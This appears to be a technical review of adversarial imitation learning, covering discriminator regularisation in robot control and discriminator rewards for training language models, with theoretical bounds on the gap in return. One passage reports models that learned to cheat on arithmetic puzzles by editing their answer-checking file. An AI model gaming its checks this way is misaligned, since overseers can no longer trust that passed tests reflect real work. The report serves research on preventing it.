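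Smoothing only the value network, Q, wasn't enough. SAM already added noise to the next action when computing its training targets, which Blondé and colleagues show is roughly equivalent to a gradient penalty on Q. But that noise smooths Q only with respect to actions, so the experiment doesn't rule out that also smoothing it with respect to states would work.

### Where to apply the penalty

In imitation learning, WGAN-GP's gradient penalty is applied to the discriminator at points on lines between the expert's state-action pairs and the policy's. Blondé and colleagues compared this penalty with two others, one applied at noisy copies of the expert's pairs, as in DRAGAN, and one at noisy copies of the policy's pairs. All three helped. The WGAN-GP penalty gave the most stable training, and it gave the highest returns on every task except the easiest.

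Their explanation is that the lines cover the region the policy has to cross to reach the expert's behaviour. As the policy improves, the lines get shorter and the penalty concentrates on the part that remains, while the noisy penalties stay spread over the same volume throughout training.

That volume was very large, though, because the noise had a variance of 10 in every coordinate, while the observations were clipped to between −5 and 5. On Walker2d, with 23 state and action variables, the noise moved a typical point by about 15 units. The two noisy penalties therefore covered almost the same region and gave similar results. The comparison is good evidence against penalising the slope almost everywhere, but it provides little evidence about a penalty applied close to the expert's data.

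Blondé and colleagues also measured how well the discriminator's slope stayed within the limit at the pairs the policy visited. Their measure is 1 if the slope is within the limit and falls towards 0 as the slope rises above it. It stayed close to 1 with the penalty on lines, close to 0 without a penalty, and between 0.1 and 0.7 with the noisy versions. Raising the penalty weight from 0.001 to 10 raised both this measure and the agents' returns. The correlation is strong, but a heavier penalty also makes the discriminator a weaker classifier, which could raise returns on its own.

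A target slope of 0 performed badly unless the penalty weight was very small. For GANs, zero-centred penalties have better theoretical support for convergence, but those theorems assume that the generator is trained using the discriminator's slope.

### Dropout, weight decay and slow discriminators

Blondé and colleagues varied one component at a time around a single group of settings and concluded that the gradient penalty was necessary and sufficient for near-expert performance in their set-up. In their study of more than 500,000 agents, Orsini and colleagues sampled dozens of settings independently at random, so each regulariser was tested with many different learning rates, network sizes and reinforcement learning algorithms.

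The study used ten tasks. Five were simulated walking and running robots, and the other five came from a simulated hand that turns a pen, opens a door or hammers a nail. The seven regularisers were:

- the gradient penalty
- spectral normalisation
- dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training
- weight decay
- Mixup, which trains the discriminator on blends of expert and policy data
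- an entropy bonus, which rewards the discriminator for uncertain outputs
- PUGAIL, a loss that treats the policy's data as unlabelled instead of as fake.

Orsini and colleagues compared them by taking the 95th percentile of the scores of all agents trained with each one. That is roughly the best score a user could expect after trying 13 random settings.

Spectral normalisation did best overall, with the gradient penalty, dropout and weight decay about equal and only slightly behind. Dropout and weight decay are standard tools from supervised learning, but they had to be unusually strong here. The best dropout rates were 50% for the inputs and 75% for the hidden units. Regularisation mattered on Humanoid and the hand tasks but helped little or not at all on HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, where off-policy agents learned quickly without it.

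Without a penalty, SAM learned almost nothing on several robots, including those four. The discriminator's learning rate probably explains much of the contradiction. Unregularised discriminators did best at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, 100 to 300 times lower than the agent's best rate. At that rate, a discriminator has little chance to overfit before the policy changes. So the gradient penalty was necessary at the settings used for SAM, but not for off-policy imitation in general.

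In a later version of their paper, Blondé and colleagues reply that the successful alternatives also limit the slope, though less directly. Dropout forces the network to give similar outputs when some of its units are missing, and earlier theory links it to a smaller Lipschitz constant in each layer. Weight decay keeps the weights small, and Mixup trains the discriminator to change gradually between the two kinds of data. On this reading, the study shows many ways to get a smooth reward.

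The reply is plausible, and it could also apply to the slow discriminators, which may not have had time to become steep. But almost anything that stops a network from overfitting also makes it smoother, so the success of these methods can't show that smoothness is the cause. A better test would compare discriminators with the same slope but different accuracy.

### Human demonstrations

Most of these results come from demonstrations by trained agents. For the door and hammer tasks, Orsini and colleagues also used human demonstrations, which changed some of their conclusions. Regularisation helped more, and the discriminator worked better with fewer hidden units and a lower learning rate. PUGAIL, otherwise one of the weaker options, beat spectral normalisation on both tasks. On the hammer task, a gradient penalty with a target slope of 0 did much better than one with a target slope of 1.

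People are harder to copy exactly because they pause to think and may act differently in the same situation. The people in these recordings also decided when the task was finished, while the agent's episodes always lasted 200 steps. The agent may therefore have to make the same movement at a different speed, which makes it easy for the discriminator to recognise regardless of its skill. This would explain why hiding the actions from the discriminator improved results with human data and usually worsened them with synthetic data.

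Orsini and colleagues suspect that it also explains why −log(1 − D) worked best with human data. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is bounded, which limits the penalty for differences the policy can't remove. Two tasks are too few to establish any of this, but they are enough reason to treat results from synthetic demonstrations alone as weak evidence about learning from human demonstrations.

### Capping the reward

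In *Exploring Gradient Explosion in Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) combined GAIL with three deterministic algorithms and two stochastic ones, and trained each 11 times on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d. All the stochastic runs converged. The deterministic algorithms learned about ten times faster when they worked, but over 36% of their runs failed. In 4 of 11 Walker2d runs with SD3, one of the deterministic algorithms, the policy's gradients exploded early in training and the agent never recovered.

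In the failed runs, the discriminator gave some of the policy's behaviour a probability D very close to 1, where the reward −log(1 − D) goes to infinity. CREDO addresses this by capping the reward at 5. The cap affects only pairs with D above 0.993, where the uncapped reward can be more than 148 times as steep as D. With CREDO, SD3 failed much less often and was still as fast. The main experiments didn't compare CREDO with a gradient penalty, so it remains unclear which works better. Orsini and colleagues had found that clipping gave only small gains with this reward, perhaps because most of their discriminators were already constrained in some other way.

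The theory behind CREDO is less convincing than the experiment. Wang and colleagues treat a deterministic policy as a bell curve around the chosen action, with a width σ that shrinks to zero. The gradient contains the gap between the expert's action and the policy's, divided by σ² and multiplied by the policy's probability density at the expert's action. For a gap of 0.1 and σ = 0.01, the gap divided by σ² is 1,000 and the density is about 10⁻²⁰. As σ shrinks with the gap fixed, the first factor grows without limit, but the density shrinks much faster, so their product goes to zero. The proof therefore does not establish that a large disagreement with the expert makes the gradient explode.

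They also argue that AIRL's reward, the logit, is safer than GAIL's because it exceeds any cap over a smaller range of D. That is true, but at a cap of 5 the range starts at D = 0.99331 for the logit and 0.99326 for GAIL's reward, a difference too small to explain a visible improvement in stability.

### An equilibrium that the entropy bonus moves

Luo, Pearce and colleagues (2024), in *C-GAIL*, used control theory to study why GAIL's returns oscillate. They modeled the training of the policy and the discriminator as a pair of differential equations. They proved that, even with unlimited data and perfectly flexible networks, training can't come to rest at its intended goal, where the policy equals the expert's and the discriminator outputs ½ everywhere.

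The cause is GAIL's optional entropy bonus, which rewards randomness in the policy. When the policy matches the expert, the discriminator gives every action the same reward, so only the bonus still pushes the policy, making it more random. Suppose an expert chooses one of two actions 90% of the time in a single-step task. With an optimal discriminator, GAIL settles at about 86% if the bonus has a weight of 0.1, and at 89.6% if the weight is 0.01. Without the bonus, matching the expert is an equilibrium again, as Luo and colleagues show. The theorem therefore describes an error caused by the bonus, and doesn't show that adversarial imitation has to miss its target.

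Their solution adds a correction, or controller, to each network's update. For a simplified GAIL that looks only one step ahead, they proved that training with both controllers converges if it starts close enough to the goal. But the policy's controller requires the expert's action probabilities, which are exactly what the algorithm is trying to learn. The practical algorithm, C-GAIL, uses only the discriminator's controller, which subtracts

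(k/2)·(D(s, a) − ½)²

from the discriminator's objective for both expert and policy data.

Luo and colleagues acknowledge that this version has no convergence guarantee, even in the one-step case. It also can't fix the fault they diagnosed, because the extra term and its gradient are zero when D = ½, so the entropy bonus still moves the policy away from that point. The term restrains a confident discriminator by limiting its outputs, whereas a gradient penalty limits its slope. In the Dirac-GAN, the term would provide almost no damping near equilibrium, because D is ½ at the data whatever the slope.

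In experiments, it nevertheless worked well. Added to DAC, with four demonstrations, it made learning about five times faster on Hopper and twice as fast on HalfCheetah, and reduced the oscillations on Ant by a factor of about ten. The states that the final policies visited were less than half as far from the expert's, by Wasserstein distance, on all five tasks. DAC normally includes a gradient penalty, so these gains probably came on top of one. With the original GAIL, the average returns and their standard deviations were:

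| Task | GAIL | C-GAIL | Behavioural cloning | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2,087 ± 187 | 2,411 ± 21 | 1,937 ± 227 | 2,408 ± 110 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,293 ± 239 | 3,435 ± 50 | 3,465 ± 151 | 3,465 ± 162 |
| Hopper | 2,579 ± 85 | 2,636 ± 8 | 2,830 ± 265 | 2,631 ± 19 |
| Swimmer | 295 ± 3 | 298 ± 0 | 298 ± 1 | 298 ± 1 |
| Walker2d | 2,589 ± 121 | 2,633 ± 12 | 2,672 ± 95 | 2,631 ± 112 |

Average return improves by a large amount only on Ant. On the other tasks, both GAIL and behavioral cloning were already close to the expert. The spread of returns also shrinks, and this benefit is more consistent across tasks than the gain in average return.

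### A reward formula found by search

The derivations of the usual reward formulas assume an optimal discriminator. Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, searched for a formula that works well in actual training. They started from four known rewards, including those of GAIL and AIRL. A language model, GPT-4.1-mini, received pairs of formulas with their scores and wrote new ones that combined them. Each candidate then trained a policy on a simplified version of the game Space Invaders, and its score was the Wasserstein distance between the policy's behaviour and the expert's. After 200 candidates and three hours, the best formula was

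r = ½·sigmoid(h)·(tanh(h) + 1),

where h is the logit. In terms of D, this equals D³/(D² + (1 − D)²). The reward is 0.001 at D = 0.1, 0.25 at D = 0.5 and 0.89 at D = 0.9, and it never exceeds 1. The searched formula therefore has a built-in cap, like CREDO, and pays almost nothing for behaviour that the discriminator clearly rejects. GAIL still pays 0.11 at D = 0.1.

Chirra and colleagues call the resulting algorithm DAIL. On Space Invaders, its distance from the expert's behaviour was 20% smaller than GAIL's. It also did better than the four known rewards on two other simple games. On five simulated robots it beat them by most measures, although AIRL had a slightly higher median. A second, independent search produced formulas of a very similar shape. The formula doesn't correspond to any standard divergence, so there is no proof of what it minimises.

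They then tested both rewards with different discriminator regularisers. The table gives average scores on three games, including the one used for the search, where 0 is random play and 1 matches the expert:

| Regulariser | GAIL | DAIL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Weight decay | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Spectral normalisation | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.73 | 0.85 |

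Chirra and colleagues took their settings from the study by Orsini and colleagues, where spectral normalisation was the best regulariser, but found it by far the worst for GAIL. One possible reason is that a strong limit on slope keeps all the logits close together. Near h = 0, an increase of 0.1 in the logit raises GAIL's reward by 7% and DAIL's by 15%, so GAIL's agent gains less from behaving better, relative to what it gets for simply staying alive. GAIL did best on average with no regulariser. The policies were trained on-policy, so this fits the earlier finding that on-policy GAIL can do without a gradient penalty. However, the gradient penalty improved GAIL's scores on two of the three games and more than halved its score on the third.

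### Adversarial Motion Priors

*AMP* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2021) introduced Adversarial Motion Priors, a form of adversarial imitation widely used in character animation and robotics. The method uses a zero-centred penalty to keep the discriminator's slope small. The agent receives one reward for a task, such as reaching a target, and another for moving like the examples in a set of motion-capture clips. The clips contain no actions, so the discriminator compares state transitions.

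It learns to give real transitions a score of 1 and the policy's transitions a score of −1, using squared errors instead of logarithms. The style reward is

r = max(0, 1 − ¼(score − 1)²),

which is 1 for a score of 1, 0.75 for a score of 0 and 0 for a score of −1. Between −1 and 1, this reward is never steeper than the discriminator itself. That avoids the steepness of −log(1 − D) near D = 1.

The penalty is R1, applied at the motion-capture transitions with a weight of 10. Peng and colleagues give the same reason for using it as Mescheder and colleagues gave for GANs, that the generator tends to overshoot the data. A policy can overshoot too, because a sloping reward keeps increasing beyond the expert's behaviour. Peng and colleagues found the penalty vital. Without it, performance fluctuated widely during training, and the trained characters moved with visible flaws.

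This seems to conflict with SAM's poor results for a target slope of 0. The two results don't isolate the effect of the target, though, because AMP learns on-policy, penalises the slope of an unbounded score instead of a probability, and applies the penalty only at the real data.

The method has also worked outside simulation. *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions* (Escontrela, Peng and colleagues, 2022) used a few seconds of motion capture from a German shepherd to train a walking policy for a four-legged robot. The policy was trained in simulation and then controlled the real robot without the discriminator.

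## Discriminator rewards for language models

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and randomly draws one according to those probabilities. A small change in the model's weights changes the probabilities smoothly, but the drawn token either stays the same or switches to another. The text therefore has no useful derivative with respect to the weights, so the discriminator's slope can't be used to update them through the text, and the model has to be trained with the discriminator's score as a reward.

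The character-level generator that Gulrajani and colleagues trained in 2017 avoided this problem by passing the probabilities for all its characters to the critic at once, without sampling. A modern language model can't easily do the same, because each token it samples becomes part of the input for the next.

Text generation is easier than robot control in that the model does not have to discover how an environment reacts to its actions. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) treats text generation as a contextual bandit, a one-step problem in which the prompt is the state and the whole answer is a single action.

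### Learning from a teacher's answers

*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2025) used a discriminator to train a small "student" model from a larger "teacher" when only the teacher's text is available. The usual method is supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's answers (*SODA*, 2026), which is the equivalent of behavioural cloning.

Their method, generative adversarial distillation (GAD), starts with a round of fine-tuning. The discriminator is a copy of the student with an extra layer that outputs a score s. Given a teacher's answer y_T and a student's answer y_S to the same prompt, it minimises

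−log sigmoid(s(y_T) − s(y_S)),

which is the relativistic loss used in R3GAN. The student learns by group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It writes eight answers to a prompt, the discriminator gives each a score r_i, and each answer gets the advantage

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

The update makes an answer's tokens more likely if the answer's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The group's mean replaces the value network.

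The teacher was GPT-5-Chat, and GPT-4o scored the answers against its own, with 50 meaning equal quality. On held-out prompts from the same collection of chats, the teacher scored 51.7 and the students scored:

| Student | Before training | Fine-tuning | GAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 |

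The largest student matched its teacher's score but wrote longer answers, averaging 439 tokens, against 329 for the teacher and 322 for the student before training. Some of the gain may come from GPT-4o giving longer answers higher scores. However, human raters also preferred GAD, choosing it in more than half of the comparisons in almost every set and rejecting it in less than 30%.

### Frozen and co-trained discriminators

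Ye and colleagues also tested whether the discriminator has to keep learning. They fine-tuned a student, trained a discriminator on that student's answers for two epochs, then froze it and used it as the reward. After about 300 steps, the student was writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens that looked nothing like the teacher's. This did not happen in thousands of steps when the discriminator trained alongside the student.

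The steering example explains why, since its critic was trained only on angles of 0 and 2 degrees but gave its highest score at −5. A frozen discriminator was likewise trained on the answers of only one early student, and nothing corrects its scores for answers unlike those. If longer answers scored slightly better in that early data, the student can keep making its answers longer. A co-trained discriminator is soon trained on the overlong answers and learns to reject them.

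Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, found a similar contrast between frozen and co-trained judges when they trained a model to write abstracts like those of biomedical papers, without naming the subject in the prompt. The frozen judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, was shown each generated abstract beside a real one and was told that the real ones were biomedical. The reward rose steadily, but 125 of the last 128 abstracts were about microplastics in Pacific oysters. With a co-trained judge, nearly all the abstracts became biomedical and stayed varied. This comparison isolates the effect of co-training less well than the one with GAD, because Haiku was also a different model from the co-trained judge, gave all-or-nothing rewards and had no training for the task.

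Co-training can also correct a fault after it appears. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic puzzles where they could cheat by editing the file that checked their answers. When passing the check was the only reward, models fine-tuned on demonstrations went on to cheat more than 96% of the time. Multiplying that reward by a discriminator's D cut the rate to 1%. Cheating increased briefly around step 30 and then almost disappeared, probably because it had become an easy way for the discriminator to recognise the model's answers. This only works if cheating is rare in the demonstrations, and here it occurred in 10% of them.

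### What normalising within a group removes

The GAD loss depends only on differences between scores, so it leaves the discriminator with an arbitrary constant, like that of a Wasserstein critic. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, proved that the optimal score is

s*(x, y) = log(p_teacher(y|x) / p_student(y|x)) + c(x),

where c(x) can be any number for each prompt x. In control tasks, such a constant could make falling over the best policy. Here, GRPO subtracts the group's mean, so c(x) cancels. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale too. Scores of 0, 10, 20 and 30 give advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, and so do scores of 5.00, 5.01, 5.02 and 5.03.

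Normalisation can't correct the order of the scores. If the discriminator ranks a long, wrong answer above a short, correct one, the update still favours the wrong answer. Normalisation can also magnify small errors. In the second set of scores above, differences of 0.01 might be noise, but they move the student as much as differences of 10. This magnification matters most when training succeeds, because the discriminator can then hardly tell the answers apart and most of the remaining differences are noise. Damani and colleagues subtract the mean but don't divide by the standard deviation.

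Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, also leave out the division, and they reduce noise in the rewards themselves. In their method, RARO, one language model both writes answers and acts as the discriminator. To discriminate, it reasons in words about an expert's answer and a generated one, then picks the expert's or declares a tie. It earns 1 for a correct pick and a smaller reward for a tie. If that smaller reward is 0.55, it should declare a tie unless it is more than 55% sure. Ties give all generated answers that are as good as the expert's the same reward, instead of 0 or 1 at random, which removes the noise. Removing ties lowered accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 41.3% to 38.6%, and removing the pairwise comparison lowered it to 36.9%. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so the effect of ties is uncertain.

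Normalisation also cancels the effect of some changes in the discriminator. Ma and colleagues give an example with two kinds of answer, A and B. The teacher gives A 80% of the time and the student 20%, so A's optimal score is 2.77 higher than B's. If half of the student's answers in the discriminator's training data come from earlier students that gave A half the time, the gap falls to 2.01, which they present as a less volatile reward. But in a group with two A's and six B's, the advantages are 1.73 and −0.58 with either gap, so the student's update is the same. The mixture can affect the student only when a group contains at least three different scores, as groups of real answers usually do.

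### Rewards for reasoning

The discriminators described so far see only the final answer, or the final answer and an expert's. In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) also show the discriminator the written reasoning. Their method, R-AIRL, also changes what the discriminator learns to separate. The positive examples are the expert's solutions and any of the model's solutions that reach the expert's final answer. The negative examples are the model's other solutions and expert solutions with deliberate errors, such as a changed number or a flipped sign. Both sets contain the expert's writing and the model's, so the discriminator can't separate them by style alone.

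The discriminator estimates at each token whether the solution so far belongs to the positive class. The token's reward is the logit, as in AIRL. The dense version scores every token, the interval version every fifteenth, and the sparse version only the last. Unscored tokens take the value of the next scored one. The algorithm then averages the rewards over each solution and normalises the averages within a group of eight solutions. Every token in a solution therefore gets the same advantage, even in the dense version, so the advantage doesn't identify which step was wrong.

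R-AIRL has three stabilisers:

- Replay buffers keep the 50 most recent batches, so the discriminator also trains on older solutions.
- The discriminator takes three steps for each policy step, to keep up with the changing policy.
- Clipping keeps each token's reward between −β and β.

In an ablation, clipping made little difference. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model solved 52% to 58% of grade-school mathematics problems (GSM8K) with various clipping limits and 58% without clipping. This may be because group normalisation already limits outliers. In a group of eight, no advantage can exceed √7 (about 2.6), however extreme the score. The algorithms used in control tasks, where CREDO's cap rescued many failing runs, had no such limit.

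The percentages of problems solved on the first attempt were:

| Test and model | Fine-tuning | R-AIRL, sparse | R-AIRL, dense | Reward for correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1 | 85.8 | 38.4 | 89.0 |
| GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B | 66.6 | 80.6 | 64.6 | 83.3 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | 76.6 | 90.4 | 89.6 | 91.6 |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1 | 48.5 | 43.8 | 53.5 |
| MMLU-Pro, Llama-3.1-8B | 47.2 | 43.3 | 37.9 | 48.4 |
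| MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-4B | 53.9 | 55.6 | 55.1 | 57.1 |

Across GSM8K, MMLU-Pro (difficult multiple-choice questions from many subjects) and a third test on medical questions, the sparse version beat fine-tuning in seven of nine cases. But its gains outside GSM8K were at most 1.7 points, which is within the margin of error. Fanconi and colleagues attribute the dense version's failures to the discriminator's mistakes on individual tokens, which make the reward noisy.

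The learned reward also helped select solutions and locate errors. Choosing the solution with the highest reward out of 16 beat choosing at random in 26 of 27 cases. When the researchers inserted one error into a correct solution, the largest drop in the dense reward came within seven tokens of the error in 55% to 81% of cases, depending on the model.

R-AIRL is weaker evidence for adversarial imitation than these results suggest. When a problem has one correct answer, checking whether the model agrees with the expert is almost the same as checking whether the model is right, so the discriminator learns from something close to a verifier (a program that checks answers). When Fanconi and colleagues removed the agreement rule and labelled all expert solutions positive and all the model's solutions negative, as GAIL does, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 31% of GSM8K problems instead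 of 56%.

### Matching a verifier

RARO doesn't use labels based on agreement, but it still comes fairly close to training with a verifier. On puzzles that require combining four numbers to make 24, it reached 54.4% accuracy, compared with 57.7% for training with a verifier's reward and 40.7% for fine-tuning. The gap was wider with a 7-billion-parameter model on harder mathematics, where RARO reached 57.5% and training with a verifier reached 66.2%.

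Bou and colleagues closed the gap on some tasks with a separate and often much larger judge. Their method, reinforced adversarial learning (RAL), uses the judge's probability D as the only reward. The judge sees the prompt and the final answer but not the reasoning. Accuracy on three tasks, in per cent, was:

| Task | Fine-tuning | Verifier's reward | RAL, smaller judge | RAL, larger judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
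| Multiplying four-digit numbers | 0.5 | 93.8 | 86.1 | 94.9 |
| Arithmetic puzzles written as code | 44.9 | 85.8 | 71.8 | 87.8 |
| Chemical formula from a molecule's structure | 94.5 | 67.9 | 77.3 | 81.6 |

On the first two tasks, RAL's lead over the verifier is within the margin of error, and RAL trained for longer. Its lead on the third task is larger. When every answer in a group is wrong, a verifier gives them all zero, and GRPO gets no training signal from the group. A judge can still score a nearly correct formula above a poor one. Fine-tuning did better than RAL on the third task, so adversarial training isn't always the best use of demonstrations.

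Results differ on how large the discriminator should be. Bou and colleagues found that larger discriminators gave better rewards, while in GAD, pairing a 3-billion-parameter student with a 7-billion-parameter discriminator lowered the student's score from 48.9 to 47.8. Ye and colleagues concluded that the two models should be evenly matched. One possible explanation is that RAL can use a more capable discriminator because it stops updating one that becomes too accurate. The difference in tasks may also matter, since recognising a wrong product requires more skill than recognising another chatbot's style. Neither paper tested these explanations.

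A discriminator doesn't always learn to recognise correct answers. When Damani and colleagues used one as the only reward for fixing bugs in programs, the model learned to make small edits, as human programmers do, but its fixes were no more likely to work. Combining the discriminator with a verifier raised accuracy from 50% to 65% and kept the edits small.

### What carries over from Wasserstein GANs

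A gradient penalty limits how fast the score changes as the input changes, but text is made of discrete tokens, so there are no inputs between "cat" and "dog" where the slope could be measured. The penalty could instead be applied to embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model's first layer produces from tokens. R1 would need little change because it uses only the slope at real samples. The WGAN-GP penalty is harder to adapt because it uses points between a real answer and a generated one. The two answers usually differ in length, and a blend of two embeddings usually corresponds to no token. A slope limit would also depend on distances between embeddings, which needn't reflect differences in meaning.

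Spectral normalisation acts on weights, so discrete inputs don't rule it out. But these discriminators start as pretrained language models, and dividing each layer's weights by their norm would change what the network computes. None of the language-model papers discussed here lists an input-slope penalty among its stabilisers. Fanconi and colleagues mention the Wasserstein GAN only as a possible direction for future work.

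The language-model papers mostly limit the discriminator in other ways, such as bounding the reward. Damani et al. and Bou et al. both use D itself as the reward, which stays between 0 and 1, whereas the logit is unbounded. Damani et al. show that, with an optimal discriminator, maximizing the average of this reward minimizes the Vincze-Le Cam divergence. As with FAIRL, though, that result concerns the reward's average value, and the policy gradient treats the discriminator as fixed. Differentiating the divergence itself would give a reward of D². A reward of D instead reduces KL(p_E‖m), where m is the average of the expert's and the model's distributions. The difference is harmless here because D and D² rank answers the same way.

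Some methods also limit the discriminator's accuracy. Damani and colleagues update theirs only when its accuracy on the latest answers falls below 80%, and RAL has a similar rule. The advice for Wasserstein critics was the opposite, to train them as close to optimality as possible, but it depended on the slope limit, which keeps even an optimal critic's scores from saturating. Without such a limit, a near-perfect discriminator with reward D gives almost every answer zero. GAD can tolerate a more accurate discriminator because its score is unbounded and GRPO removes the scale. In a GAD run by Ma and colleagues, the discriminator ranked the teacher's answer higher 89% of the time on average, and the student still improved.

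The circling seen in GANs also occurs with text. When Damani and colleagues trained a discriminator on full stories, the discriminator relied heavily on length, and the length of the model's stories swung widely during training. Training was steadier when the discriminator instead saw short descriptions of each story's plot, style and tone, written by another language model. Using descriptions is a more direct way to limit what the discriminator can respond to than a slope penalty. However, someone has to choose the features to describe, and the model gets no reward for matching anything the descriptions leave out.

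Replay is the most common stabiliser in these systems. Ma and colleagues isolated its effect by replacing half of GAD's discriminator data with comparisons from recent steps. Average scores rose by 1.0 to 2.0 points across two students and three automatic judges. In one run, the discriminator's accuracy fell below chance once with replay and six times without it. They show that replay makes the reward more accurate if it reduces the variance by more than the bias it adds, but they assume this condition instead of proving it. Replay can also destabilise training. In the Dirac-GAN with a linear loss, replaying the generator's recent positions delays the discriminator's response, and a short delay makes the circles grow.

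Bou and colleagues combined a bounded reward, limits on judge updates, replay and a slowly changing average of the judge's weights for their hardest task, which was writing grant proposal abstracts from a title alone. Researchers who had or were studying for biomedical doctorates mistook the real abstract for the generated one in 55% of pairs, up from 44% before training. Even with these measures, the rate at which the generated abstracts fooled automatic judges rose and fell repeatedly during training.

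## What stable training does not guarantee about the reward

Suppose the losses in adversarial training stop swinging and the discriminator can hardly tell the learner's behaviour from the expert's. The expert was presumably pursuing a true reward, such as distance walked or games won, that the learner never saw. How much of that reward the learner earns depends on conditions that we can't confirm from a steady loss curve.

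### A bound on the gap in return

One guarantee does hold. Let r be the true reward, and suppose that it is L-Lipschitz in the metric that defines the Wasserstein distance W. A policy's expected return J is the average of r over its normalised occupancy measure, divided by 1 − γ, so

J_E − J_π = (E_E[r] − E_π[r]) / (1 − γ).

Dividing r by L gives a 1-Lipschitz function, and by duality the two averages of such a function can't differ by more than W. Therefore

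|J_E − J_π| ≤ L·W(p_E, p_π) / (1 − γ).

*How does Your RL Agent Explore?* (Nkhumise, Basu and colleagues, 2024) gives this proof and credits the bound to a 2015 paper by Pirotta and colleagues. With L = 1, a distance of 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the gap is at most 1. If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, the highest possible return is 100, so the learner loses at most 1% of that. No tighter bound is possible without knowing more about the reward, because the true reward could be an optimal critic, which is itself 1-Lipschitz, and the gap would then be exactly W/(1 − γ).

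The bound assumes nothing about the environment. If a slight lean makes a robot fall, the fall shows up in the learner's occupancy measure and increases W. Bounds that start from errors in single actions need much stronger assumptions. *Tight Performance Guarantees of Imitator Policies with Continuous Actions* (2022) derives one for behavioural cloning that requires the learner's Q-function to be Lipschitz. The known way to ensure this is γL_p(1 + L_π) < 1, where L_p and L_π are the Lipschitz constants of the environment and the policy. With γ = 0.99 and L_π = 1, every step of the environment would have to shrink differences by about half.

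The reward has to be Lipschitz, though, and many natural rewards aren't. A reward of 1 when the ball is in the goal and 0 otherwise jumps at the goal line. A learner whose shots all stop a millimetre short could be very close to the expert in Wasserstein distance and never score.

The other premise, that W is small, is harder to check. Stanczuk and colleagues found that critics estimate the distance badly. By duality, even a critic that is 1-Lipschitz gives only a *lower* bound on W, while the guarantee needs an upper bound. For example, a critic that gives every input the same score estimates the distance as 0. A small difference between the expert's and the policy's scores can therefore mean either that the policy matches the expert or that the critic has failed to detect a mismatch.

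One can compute the distance between recorded state-action pairs directly, without the critic, as Chirra and colleagues did when they evaluated trained policies. But this gives the distance to the demonstrations, and the bound requires the distance to the expert's full distribution of state-action pairs. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) proved in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* that the two can differ greatly. They considered a high-dimensional Gaussian whose samples have a length of about 1. Its Wasserstein distance from a set of its own samples stays above 1.1 unless the number of samples grows faster than any polynomial in the dimension. A generator that memorised those samples would be at distance 0 from its training data and more than 1 from the true distribution.

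At a distance of 1.1, the bound in the example above rises from 1 to 110, which is more than the highest possible return. An expert's behaviour probably varies in far fewer directions than such a Gaussian, so the figure illustrates a risk and is not an estimate for robots.

### Differences that the discriminator cannot detect

Arora and colleagues argued that GANs actually minimise a weaker quantity, which they called the neural net distance. For a class F of functions that the discriminator network can compute, it is

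d_F(p_E, p_π) = max over f in F of (E_E[f] − E_π[f]).

If F contained every 1-Lipschitz function, this would be the Wasserstein distance. A network with n parameters can compute only some of those functions, which makes the resulting distance much easier to estimate from samples. The number of samples needed for an error of ε grows roughly as n/ε², apart from a logarithmic factor, rather than exponentially with the dimension of the data.

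The same theorem implies that a generator can produce only a fixed set of roughly n/ε² samples without being detected, because every discriminator in the class scores that set almost the same as the full distribution. Giving the discriminator more data doesn't help, because the limit comes from its size.

This proves that such a generator exists, but not that training finds it. Later results are more favourable. *Distribution Approximation and Statistical Estimation Guarantees of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) describes cases in which a small neural net distance implies a small Wasserstein distance, if some generator can reproduce the data exactly.

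In imitation learning, an undetected difference matters only if the true reward depends on it. Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, turned this into a bound. Suppose that the true reward is a weighted sum of functions that the discriminator can compute, r = c₀ + c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + …, and that F also contains the negative of each function. No f_i can then have averages that differ by more than d_F, so

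J_E − J_π ≤ (|c₁| + |c₂| + …)·d_F / (1 − γ).

For r = 2f₁ + 3f₂, a neural net distance of 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the gap is at most 5.

The bound no longer holds if the reward depends on something the discriminator can't compute. Suppose an expert drives clockwise round a circular track and the learner drives anticlockwise at the same speed. A discriminator whose only input is the car's position outputs ½ everywhere, because both cars spend equal time at every point. If the true reward is for driving clockwise, the learner has failed completely even though the discriminator is at its ideal equilibrium.

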